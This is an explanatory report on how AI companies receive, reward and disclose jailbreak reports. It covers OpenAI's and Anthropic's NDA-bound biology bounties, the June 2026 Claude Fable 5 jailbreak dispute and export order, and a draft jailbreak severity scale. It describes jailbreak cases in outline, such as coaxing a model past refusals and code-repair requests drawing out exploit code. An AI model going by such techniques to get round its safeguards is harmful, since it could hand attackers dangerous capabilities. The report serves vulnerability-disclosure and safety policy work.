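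Disagreement about impact comes partly from how security teams define harm. Google told researchers that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That would be a good reason to ignore a bug in ordinary software, since people who break only their own account hurt nobody else. It is also a fair reason to ignore a jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear. OpenAI's examples of what it won't reward include rude language and information anyone could find through a search engine. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* similarly excluded harmful answers already available online.

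The argument fails for the kind of jailbreak Barton-Cooper reported. If someone uses a chatbot's answer to make a chemical weapon, the victims are outside the session, even though the attacker never broke into anyone else's account. A company could keep excluding trivial cases and still accept reports of universal jailbreaks that produce detailed answers on a short list of dangerous subjects, as Anthropic does.

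Even when a company responds to a report, it and the finder may disagree about how dangerous the model's answers are. Gleave says that developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity. Companies have an incentive to rate a jailbreak as less severe because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Researchers have an incentive to rate it as more severe, especially when their payment depends on the rating.

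When OpenAI opened its first bug bounty in 2023, it excluded model safety issues because they were not "individual, discrete bugs" that it could fix directly, as TechTarget reported. Google went further and said that fully preventing jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible". Both companies are probably right about jailbreaks as a whole, but a developer can often block a single technique, as Peng and colleagues showed. Even without a fix, the developer can search its logs for people already using the technique.

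Unreliable results need not stop developers from accepting jailbreak reports. OpenAI accepts reports of hijacked agents if the attack works at least half the time, and a company could set a similar threshold for jailbreaks.

Google's alternative is the feedback button in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried it, they could give an answer a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe", but they had nowhere to describe the method that had produced it, and Google did not acknowledge the report. They could also use a form for unlawful content, which warns that Google may take no action. These options are adequate for reporting one bad answer but poor for reporting a technique that works on hundreds of questions.

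Piao and colleagues recommend dedicated reporting channels and monitoring for trends, without arguing that companies should include content problems in their bounty programmes. These measures would meet most of Google's objections if someone read the reports.

### The reporter's legal risk

Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that trying to get harmful answers from a model breaks developers' usage policies, even if the person intends to report the result. The developer can close the account and might have grounds to sue.

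A ban is the more likely penalty, and it does the most harm to people who follow the rules. Bans did not stop Pliny or Boko Haram's trained users. A researcher who works under their own name and needs the same account for their job has much more to lose, and once banned, they cannot check whether a jailbreak they reported still works.

Many companies offer a safe harbour for security research. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and in 18% of those that did not. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave doubt that these safe harbours clearly cover jailbreaks, because the programmes that offer them so often exclude jailbreaks.

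The protection can also come with conditions. OpenAI's 2023 bounty rules required researchers to keep a flaw confidential until the company authorised its release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. Anyone who used threats to get a response lost the safe harbour (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Under xAI's policy, bounty participants take part at their own risk and can recover no more than $200 in damages from the company.

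In 2024 Shayne Longpre and other AI researchers called on developers to promise not to sue people who test models in good faith or suspend their accounts. Protection from suspension matters because a company can stop a researcher's work without going to court. HackerOne later wrote a standard safe harbour for AI research, but it binds only the companies that adopt it.

It is hard to know how often the legal risk stops people from reporting, because a researcher who decides not to test, or who finds something and keeps quiet, leaves no public record. Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not cite a case of a developer suing someone over a jailbreak, and their example of a researcher who went public because of legal threats involves Microsoft's ordinary software. Even a small risk may deter an amateur who has no lawyer and no prospect of payment.

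### Whether fear of liability explains the silence

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some companies ignore reports because answering could hurt them in court. They quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that when developers document their models' risks, "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence." A plaintiff has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, which is easier if its own staff wrote that a jailbreak was dangerous and then did too little about it.

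That is a better reason for a company not to invite reports than to ignore one it has already received. xAI's automated reply to Barton-Cooper's email was evidence that the company had received it. A jury might think worse of a company that never opened a warning about chemical weapons than of one that investigated and fixed what it could.

Their main evidence that companies worry about liability is OpenAI's April 2026 testimony in favour of SB 3444, a bill that would limit developers' liability for mass harm caused with their models. OpenAI backed away from the bill after public criticism. The testimony shows that OpenAI cares about being sued, but the company also pays people to find biological jailbreaks in its models, which creates the kind of record it should avoid under the theory. The confidentiality terms on those bounties may reduce the risk by keeping the findings from the public,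 but OpenAI still has its own records.

For xAI there is a simpler explanation than a legal strategy. The company published a safety policy in August 2025 and almost immediately broke it by releasing a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, according to Drew in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. Barton-Cooper sent his report only weeks later, and a company struggling to follow its own new policy could easily have left a safety inbox unattended.

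OpenAI's response to Mindgard also seems to reflect priorities more than fear of liability. The images already posed a legal risk when Mindgard reported them in May, but OpenAI did more once the BBC was asking questions. Publicity may have made a lawsuit seem more likely, so the liability theory could still be right. An internal instruction not to answer reports, or a change in how often companies reply after a change in the law, would be stronger evidence for it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer neither, so their theory remains a plausible guess.

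The remedy depends on why companies don't answer. If they are afraid of lawsuits, they may need some legal protection for acting on a report in good faith. If they are short of staff or not paying attention, small changes could help a lot. In *About Jailbreaks/Safety Bypasses reports*, a thread on OpenAI's own forum, a user who had noticed that detailed reports rarely get an answer suggested a few standard replies, such as "duplicate report" or "resolved report". Others objected that many of these problems are research questions with no quick fix, but a company can tell someone it has read their report before it has solved the problem.

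## OpenAI's biology bounties: paid reports under a non-disclosure agreement

OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public bounties, but since July 2025 it has offered selected researchers money for universal jailbreaks that get its models to answer dangerous questions about biology. All participants must sign an NDA.

### Four versions of the programme

The first version covered ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all ten biological and chemical questions using a single jailbreak prompt in a fresh chat each time. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts would receive $10,000, and OpenAI could pay smaller sums for partial success.

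OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) repeated the offer a few weeks later, adding that the prompt must not set off the moderation system. The third version, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), cut the questions to five and dropped the $10,000 prize. Testing ran from 28 April to 27 July, according to heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*.

On 9 July OpenAI (2026) turned this into a continuing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward. The higher reward also applied to GPT-5.5 for the remaining 18 days of testing.

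| Applications opened | Model | Questions | Top reward |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 |
| 25 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5, in the Codex desktop app only | 5 | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| 9 July 2026, no closing date | GPT-5.6 | Not announced | $50,000 |

The entry rules have hardly changed. OpenAI invites biology red-teamers from a list of those it already trusts, and considers applications from others with experience in AI red teaming, security or biology. In 2025 applicants also had to submit a 150-word plan.

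For the first three versions, OpenAI said the NDA covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", where completions are the model's answers. Participants in those versions therefore cannot publish the jailbreak or the dangerous text it produced, reveal that they found anything, or show anyone OpenAI's emails judging their work. In the July 2026 announcement, OpenAI says only that participants will sign an NDA.

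### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic's CBRN bounty is similar. It is open only to people Anthropic has accepted, and in May 2025 its target changed from unreleased classifiers to the new Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) lists payments of $1,500 to $26,000, with more for jailbreaks that work on more questions and draw better answers. Anthropic calculated that a skilled tester who needs 50 hours to earn the top payment makes $520 an hour. Fifty hours was the average for the four people who finished its public challenge in February 2025.

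Anthropic restricts disclosure more explicitly than OpenAI does. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote its rule against revealing any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without express consent.

Anthropic is much more relaxed about researchers disclosing ordinary bugs in its code and infrastructure. In the May 2026 rules for its security bounty, it supports their right to publish once the timing is agreed, and promises never to stop them reporting similar flaws to other companies. Its programme for cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 also lets people publish at an agreed time and requires no NDA.

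Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the cyber and CBRN programmes to outside pressure, since Anthropic opened the cyber one after the US government intervened over Fable 5. They may be right, but another plausible explanation is that many people who defend computer networks could use news of a hacking jailbreak, while hardly anyone outside the AI companies and governments could do anything useful with news of a biological one.

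### The case for secrecy

A detailed answer about making a weapon is dangerous even after the developer retrains a classifier to block the jailbreak that produced it, because screenshots of the answer can still circulate. The test questions may be sensitive too. When someone on the programmers' forum Hacker News asked why OpenAI had not published them, another user suggested that a truly dangerous question would contain some of the expertise an attacker needs.

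Leaking the prompt could be worse than leaking one answer. Anthropic expects that a person with only basic scientific training would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a CBRN weapon, and so would need a universal jailbreak, one that keeps working across the whole subject. Its 2025 report ranked a publicly known universal jailbreak as the most important threat, above one that attackers find themselves or buy. The four participants who finished Anthropic's public challenge each needed at least 33 hours, and a published prompt would save an attacker most of that work.

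Part of this argument still applies after a fix, since the jailbreak may work on other models and an attacker could adapt the old prompt to get past the new classifier.

Vetting limits how many people see the answers and lets OpenAI know who they are. A Hacker News user who disliked the closed entry list offered one other justification for it, that OpenAI does not have to wonder whether a stranger asking about pathogens is taking part in the challenge or planning an attack. If anyone could join, an attacker could claim to be a tester.

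These are good reasons to keep prompts and answers secret, perhaps permanently, but none of them requires a researcher to hide that the safeguards failed.

### Objections to the agreements

Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would promise silence in return for "the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", when the organisation might not pay. She also co-wrote ISO 29147, the international standard for disclosing software flaws. In a 2020 investigation by the security magazine CSO, she said that requiring silence from people who report flaws breaks the standard's process, because it is meant to get guidance to the people a flaw affects as well as reports to the vendor.

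CSO's main example was Jonathan Leitschuh, who found a serious flaw in the video-calling program Zoom. He turned down a bounty because it came with an NDA, gave Zoom a 90-day deadline, and published when the company had still not released a fix. Zoom fixed the flaw after widespread bad press. If Leitschuh had taken the money, he would have given up the threat of publication. In *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure*, Schneier (2025) still considers that threat essential to private reporting.

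Moussouris was talking about software, and publicity does much less to protect people from a biological jailbreak. But CSO notes that the standard also lists informing public policy as a reason to publish, and governments deciding how to regulate these models need to know how often the safeguards fail.

Neither company's published wording sets an end date for confidentiality, so a participant could still be bound after the company has retired the model. Anthropic's own figures make this hard to justify. It says it can often deal with a jailbreak in one to ten days by adjusting its classifiers. Building a new classifier takes under an hour and evaluating it takes another hour or two, though deployment can add days. Even for attacks that need an entirely new defence, Anthropic allows only weeks or months.

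**OpenAI judges the submissions itself, and outsiders cannot check its decisions.** Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that participants cannot see the criteria and have no independent expert to appeal to. A Hacker News user pointed out that OpenAI could refuse to pay and "still spike the story", because the NDA would apply either way. The NDA also covers communications, so a rejected participant could not publish the rejection. A commenter on Schneier's post adds that researchers bound by NDAs cannot compare notes to find out whether a programme is wrongly closing reports as duplicates.

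OpenAI also pays the full prize only to the first winner. One person in the Hacker News thread defended this, saying that bounties have never paid twice for the same bug. Another replied that the challenge could have several different solutions. That is a fair answer, since someone who reports a second universal jailbreak has told OpenAI about a second weakness.

**Other developers may not hear about the weakness.** Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether a participant may warn other companies whose models have the same weakness. The company that receives the report could pass it on. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an agreement for sharing such information among its members, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But the participant has no obvious way to check whether the company has shared the report, and developers outside the agreement may not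 be told.

**People who won't sign have few alternatives.** Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that such people have nowhere safe to report a CBRN jailbreak to developers, which seems too strong in Anthropic's case. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* links to a form for universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats, and its security bounty rules give an email address for jailbreaks of any kind. Anthropic mentions no reward for using either, and it is unclear what the finder could publish afterwards.

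The objection is stronger against OpenAI, which tells people interested in jailbreaks to apply for its private programmes. When Mindgard reported a jailbreak outside those programmes, it at first got only an automated response.

Many people in the Hacker News thread also thought $25,000 was too little. One had won considerably more from a cryptocurrency start-up for a similar challenge. Others suspected a publicity stunt in which OpenAI would put off serious testers with its terms and then boast that nobody had broken the model. Another thought that shutting out unvetted hackers would encourage them to sell what they found to criminals.

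The thread is weak evidence of what skilled jailbreakers think, because anyone could comment and few commenters showed signs that they could have won. However, Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote one user who said the work was very much within their areas of interest, but that an NDA was "a lot to ask". OpenAI doubled the reward eleven weeks after opening the GPT-5.5 round, which partly addresses the complaint about money, but it kept the NDA.

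### What the companies have published

OpenAI does not appear to have published a payout or a result from any version of its bounty. In the GPT-5.5 system card, which describes the model's risks and safeguards, OpenAI says the bounty is meant to reveal whether a universal jailbreak exists so the company can quickly deal with it. That round was just starting at the time. When OpenAI raised the reward in July, it did not say whether anyone had won the earlier reward.

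The increase could mean that nobody had succeeded, that too few skilled people had applied, or that someone had won and OpenAI wanted more reports like theirs. Outside OpenAI, the only people who know the reason are bound by the NDA not to reveal it.

Anthropic has published a little more. It said in a 2025 report that the bounty and other red teaming had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, that most of them produced much worse answers than an unprotected model would give, and that it had effective remedies for all of them. When it compared classifiers using attacks from earlier bounty testing, the old system blocked 93.1% of the attacks that had drawn out substantial detail, and the new one blocked 98.3%. Anthropic did not say how much it had paid or how long the jailbreaks took to find, although it had published its payouts for the public challenge.

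### Secret outputs, publishable findings

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a compromise. An NDA would still cover harmful answers and full prompts, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. They could also tell governments and any other developer whose models were affected. OpenAI's current wording restricts "findings" in the same way as prompts and answers, even though some findings are harmless, such as the fact that a safeguard failed on a certain date.

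OpenAI already publishes findings of this kind when it chooses to. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of testing, often within hours, and that the jailbreaks did not seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI worked to block the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected to find similar ones. Customers and governments can learn a great deal from this without attackers being given a prompt. The institute had help that an attacker would lack, including live feedback on how the classifiers had labelled each exchange.

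Those jailbreaks concerned hacking, and OpenAI controlled the document. Still, the passage is unflattering, which is some evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI uses secrecy only to protect its reputation. It also makes the non-disclosure agreement harder to defend, since bounty participants could write a similar paragraph about biology, naming the model and stating how many of the questions the jailbreak answered, how long it took to find, and when OpenAI received the report and fixed the problem.

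Describing the technique is riskier, because even an outline like CERT/CC's can help attackers. For a biological jailbreak, it would be safer to withhold the technique until every affected developer has had time to block it, and to withhold it permanently if an open model is still vulnerable.

If researchers have to wait for a fix before publishing, a company can keep them quiet by never declaring the problem fixed. A set waiting period prevents that but may end while the jailbreak still works. Researchers could instead be allowed to publish the basic facts after, say, 90 days, whether or not the problem is fixed, but have to keep the technique secret until it is. Judging by Anthropic's estimates, 90 days would be more than enough for most fixes.

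Publishing even the basic facts about a jailbreak may encourage other people to look for it. But a determined attacker would learn little from a researcher's confirmation that a universal jailbreak exists, because OpenAI itself writes in the GPT-5.6 system card that some are likely to exist for any model.

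## Claude Fable 5 in June 2026: a public post and a report to the government

Under a bounty agreement, only the finder and the developer know about a jailbreak. In June 2026 the US government also learned of a jailbreak, and about a day later it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. The same week, Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have jailbroken one of those models. Anthropic denied the claim and did not withdraw the model in response to it.

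### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few members of Project Glasswing, a scheme that lets trusted organisations use Anthropic's best hacking models to find and fix flaws in important software. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone else. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch. When a classifier blocked a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead.

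Pliny posted his claim soon after the launch. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes his screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, and a text he said was the model's system prompt. Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not written some of these answers, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after a refusal, which works on nearly every language model, but had not bypassed the separate classifiers that guard against the most dangerous uses. Anthropic also searched recent traffic and found no sign that anyone had bypassed them.

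Bruce Schneier nevertheless wrote on his blog, Schneier on Security, that it had taken only days to bypass the model's restrictions. The disagreement is partly about the word "jailbreak", since someone can defeat a model's refusal training and still get nothing dangerous from it. Outsiders had little evidence to judge by, because a screenshot does not prove which model wrote an answer and only Anthropic could search its own traffic.

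Amazon's researchers were also testing Fable 5 that week. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was one of the first members of Glasswing. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned his researchers' jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* adds that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

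On Friday 12 June, shortly after 5 p.m. in Washington, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an export control order. Anthropic now needed government approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national. Under American export rules, giving a foreigner access counts as an export even inside the United States, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. The US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

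Two weeks later the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

### When Amazon told Anthropic

Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak, but the accounts leave the date uncertain. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic". Three days before their article, Kahn (2026) had written in *‘Fix this code’* that it was unclear when Amazon first made contact. Anthropic's timeline gives no date, and Amazon says it doesn't share the details of its discussions with governments.

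Anthropic almost certainly had the report before the order arrived. Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer who objects to non-disclosure agreements, says the company had privately sent it to her for her opinion and that nobody expected export controls. An unnamed source close to the administration suggested to Axios that the choice of Moussouris helped provoke the order, which makes sense only if Anthropic had consulted her before it was issued.

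The exact date Amazon wrote to Anthropic does not matter much, because even a message sent on launch day would have given Anthropic only two days before Jassy spoke to Bessent. That might have been enough for a simple adjustment to the classifiers, but it would have been very little time for a difficult one.

The accounts also conflict on who started the conversation with the government. Herrera and Nolan's sources at Amazon say that Jassy happened to bring the matter up. But *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, Amazon was responding to a request, whereas if Jassy volunteered the finding, he went over the developer's head within days of the launch.

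### How serious the finding was

Amazon's researchers made ordinary requests to repair code, and Fable 5's answers included security findings. In one case the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw. *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris's post on the site of her company, Luta Security, says that the flaws in the test code were either already publicly known or planted by the researchers.

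Anthropic later tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's weakest. Anthropic concluded that the technique had drawn out routine defensive work and none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

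These tests are good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers almost nothing new. They are weaker evidence about the technique, because the same requests might have uncovered flaws in other code that only a Mythos-class model could find. Anthropic also had a strong financial interest in the conclusion. Investors had just valued it at $965 billion, and it had filed to list its shares.

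Moussouris went further than Anthropic and denied that the technique was a bypass. In her view, the researchers had asked the model to do what defenders need it to do, which is to repair code, explain why the repair matters and check that it works. The Decoder reports that she called the technique "Defense Oriented Prompting" and the government's order an "own goal". She also wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying to fix it would only make the model worse at defence.

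She appears to have been the only outside expert who had read the report, which makes her opinion the most informed outside the companies and the government. But Anthropic chose her, and she already had strong views on export controls. She had spent years as a government adviser renegotiating an international agreement whose 2013 wording had accidentally restricted the disclosure of software flaws.

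About 100 security professionals, including people from Google, Nvidia, Adobe and Zoom, signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, organised it. Kahn quotes their argument that Mythos-class models are good at finding flaws and writing exploits but "not uniquely good at these tasks". The signatories pointed out that security teams already used rival models, some of them Chinese, for the same work, and warned against taking the best tools away from defenders. Moussouris says that her fellow signatories had not yet read Amazon's report, so their letter is much better evidence of how useful such models are to defenders than of what Amazon found.

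The administration believed that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities, but it has not published evidence for this. Nolan cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a group linked to China was already using the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish why they suspected this, and Anthropic said that the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations. If officials had evidence of this use, it would be the best justification for acting within a day.

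### Whether Anthropic dismissed the report

David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote on X that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had come forward with a jailbreak, and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. "Dario refused," Sacks wrote, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there had been a "lack of seriousness" about the release. The source said that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated, and that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

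People close to Anthropic describe a sudden ultimatum. They told Axios that the government rang at 1 p.m. on Friday, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. Officials say that they had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to act. (The Decoder's account has the 90 minutes starting with the written order at 5:20 p.m.)

Both sides agree that Amodei did not think the finding justified withdrawing the model. He argued that the finding was narrow, and Anthropic said after the shutdown that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Given Anthropic's later tests, that position is reasonable, but it is only an argument against withdrawing the model. Anthropic could have held it and still promised to block the technique, as it eventually did, and according to the government source, such a promise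 might have been enough.

It would not have been enough if officials were insisting, as other press accounts said, on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no developer can offer.

Anthropic and the administration also distrusted each other before Amazon reported the jailbreak. Earlier in the year the administration had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. Officials were also unhappy about how many foreign organisations had access to Mythos, and the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to Herrera and Nolan, who cite the Washington Post. Amazon's jailbreak may have been more the trigger for the order than the reason for it, and the government might have treated the same report about another company's model differently. An official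 told Axios that the government saw no comparable threat in the models already on the market, because none exceeded the level Mythos had set.

### The new classifier

Anthropic and the government ended the dispute with a fix to the safeguards. Over about two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in ordinary coding. Anthropic says what gets through is too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, users see a notice and Opus 4.8 takes over.

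Moussouris was therefore wrong that nobody could block the technique, at least as Amazon described it, but right that blocking it would mean blocking more harmless requests too. Anthropic hasn't said how many more it now blocks, so it is hard to tell how much honest programmers lost. The benefit is also doubtful, because in Anthropic's tests Opus 4.8 was among the models that had found the same flaws. A user whom the classifier blocks may get much the same answer from that older model.

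Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the department that issued the order, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that the researchers found both extraordinarily strong. If that summary is fair, the government's own testers found little wrong with the safeguards in place on 12 June.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) offers some independent support for the new version. It reports a test by FAR.AI, Adam Gleave's non-profit, of how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. FAR.AI ran the test after Fable 5's return, so it does not show whether Pliny had jailbroken the model in its first week.

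Security professionals still found the public models restrictive months later. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that, as of October, the safeguards on its generally available models blocked most cyber work and that the company was still trying to reduce false alarms. Vetted professionals can now apply for one of three tiers of access with fewer blocks.

### Taking a jailbreak to a government

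A government can force a company to act, which almost no finder can do alone. That power could be valuable for reports like Rich Barton-Cooper's email to xAI about a chemical weapon, which went unanswered. An official who took the email seriously could at least have made sure that somebody at the company opened it.

Once a finder reports a jailbreak to the government, the finder has no say in what the government does. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's leading models, but the government acted against only one developer. It is unclear whether he expected export controls. The controls cut off hundreds of millions of users, according to Anthropic, including customers of Amazon's own cloud service. One Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that their company had "snitched".

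Details of the private report also became public. By 15 June, national news outlets were explaining what Amazon's researchers had asked Fable 5 to do, because Moussouris and others had to describe the technique to argue that it was harmless. Fable 5 was offline at the time, so nobody could try the technique on it until the new classifier was ready. If the government had ordered a fix but left the model running, many people would have rushed to try the technique after reading about it.

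Competitors could also misuse reports to the government. The Next Web warned that companies had gained "a new weapon" if a call to the Treasury could take a model off the market. Amazon is a poor example of such misuse, since it had billions of dollars invested in Anthropic and its own service suffered. A direct rival would have fewer reasons to hold back and a strong incentive to describe a minor jailbreak as a threat to national security.

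Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, feared that harsh treatment would make AI companies less open with the government about their models. Anthropic, however, promised to notify officials whenever it learned of a significant jailbreak, and to share its new safeguards so that officials could test them. Anyone who reports a serious jailbreak to Anthropic can now expect the company to tell the government.

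Some of the damage in June occurred because there was no agreed procedure. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommended that the government set up a single point of contact to receive jailbreak reports, assess their severity and respond accordingly. CNAS (2026) also proposed monthly meetings between AI developers, CAISI and the National Security Agency. A single point of contact would help people who find jailbreaks but cannot call a cabinet secretary. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have needed personal contacts to get even AI companies to pay attention to their findings.

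Lawyers also doubted that the government had used the right legal powers. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order relied on powers never designed for AI systems that people use over the internet, and that it stood on "very shaky legal ground". The controls ended before a court could rule on them.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic called Amazon's finding minor and the government called it a threat to national security, but they had no shared measure of severity that could have reduced their disagreement. At the start of July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels, None (CJS-0), Low, Medium, High and Critical (CJS-4), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

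An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the points. Two concern what an attacker gains:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available. The top score, 4, is for answers that match or greatly speed up the work of experts and could have severe consequences.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single flaw scores 0.

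The other two concern how soon the jailbreak could cause trouble:

- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker who already has the technique would need to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which an assessor may raise, for example because no fix is expected soon or because the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

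Capability gain depends on when it is assessed. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. As SecurityBrief UK explains, a jailbreak counts as severe only if it goes beyond what is widely available or greatly reduces the expertise, time or money an attacker needs. An embargo that made sense at first may therefore become pointless when cheaper models catch up, unless the technique also works on newer, more capable ones.

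By Anthropic's reasoning, both of June's jailbreaks would be CJS-0, because Anthropic said that Pliny's answers contained only public information and that weaker models could match Amazon's results. The scale would not have settled the dispute with the government, because the two sides disagreed about capability gain itself. But it would have made clear what they needed to test, and an independent laboratory could have run Amazon's requests on other models within a day or two. The draft leaves open who should do the scoring, and a developer that scores its own jailbreaks has an interest in scoring them low.

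Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams have used for about two decades to rate software flaws. A software flaw usually has the same technical effect regardless of what other products are on the market, but a jailbreak's capability gain falls as soon as a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards.

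### One jailbreak scored twice

A technique that is already public gets the maximum score for discoverability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero. The finder's choice between reporting and posting therefore changes the jailbreak's severity rating. The scores in the example below are invented, and every axis runs from 0 to 4.

| Axis | Confidential report | Public post |
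|---|---:|---:|
| Capability gain | 2 | 2 |
| Breadth | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of weaponization | 3 | 3 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 |
| **Total** | **6** | **10** |

The jailbreak produces the same answers in both columns. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the four levels above zero divide the 16 possible points evenly, so that 5 to 8 points is Medium and 9 to 12 is High. The jailbreak would then go from Medium to High on the day the finder posts it, because each level spans four points and four extra points always raise a jailbreak by one level.

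Because each level is several times as serious as the one before, adding points multiplies the estimated danger. If "several" means five, publication raises the estimated danger of any jailbreak with some capability gain about fivefold. Multiplying is sensible because the harm from a jailbreak depends on both how much each malicious user can do with it and how many such users there are. But five may be too low a multiple for a post that thousands of people see. The scale also doesn't account for the size of the audience, so a prompt on an obscure forum gets the same full mark as one that Pliny has shared with his followers.

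The draft is ambiguous about how to score jailbreaks that are both confidential and easy to find. Anthropic gives full marks to a technique so obvious that it "might as well be public", but zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. Amazon's finding fits both descriptions, because the requests were ordinary and Amazon was a trusted partner. It would be safer to score such a jailbreak as if it were public, because the reporter's silence doesn't stop others from finding it. A score of zero would imply that the developer could take its time over a jailbreak that attackers are likely to find first.

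The scale may also give impatient finders a reason to post jailbreaks publicly. Someone who thinks a developer is neglecting a confidential report can move it up the queue by posting the jailbreak, which raises its severity. If a company paid by severity, it would also offer less for a jailbreak the finder had kept private than for the same one posted on X. The company could avoid this by leaving discoverability out of the payment calculation.

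By November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had also proposed a rating system for jailbreaks, similar to the one for software flaws, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble the first three of Anthropic's axes.

### Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks

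On 30 June, along with Fable 5's return, Anthropic announced a HackerOne programme for people who find cyber jailbreaks in the model. The programme pays nothing, but finders don't have to sign an NDA and may publish at a time agreed with the company.

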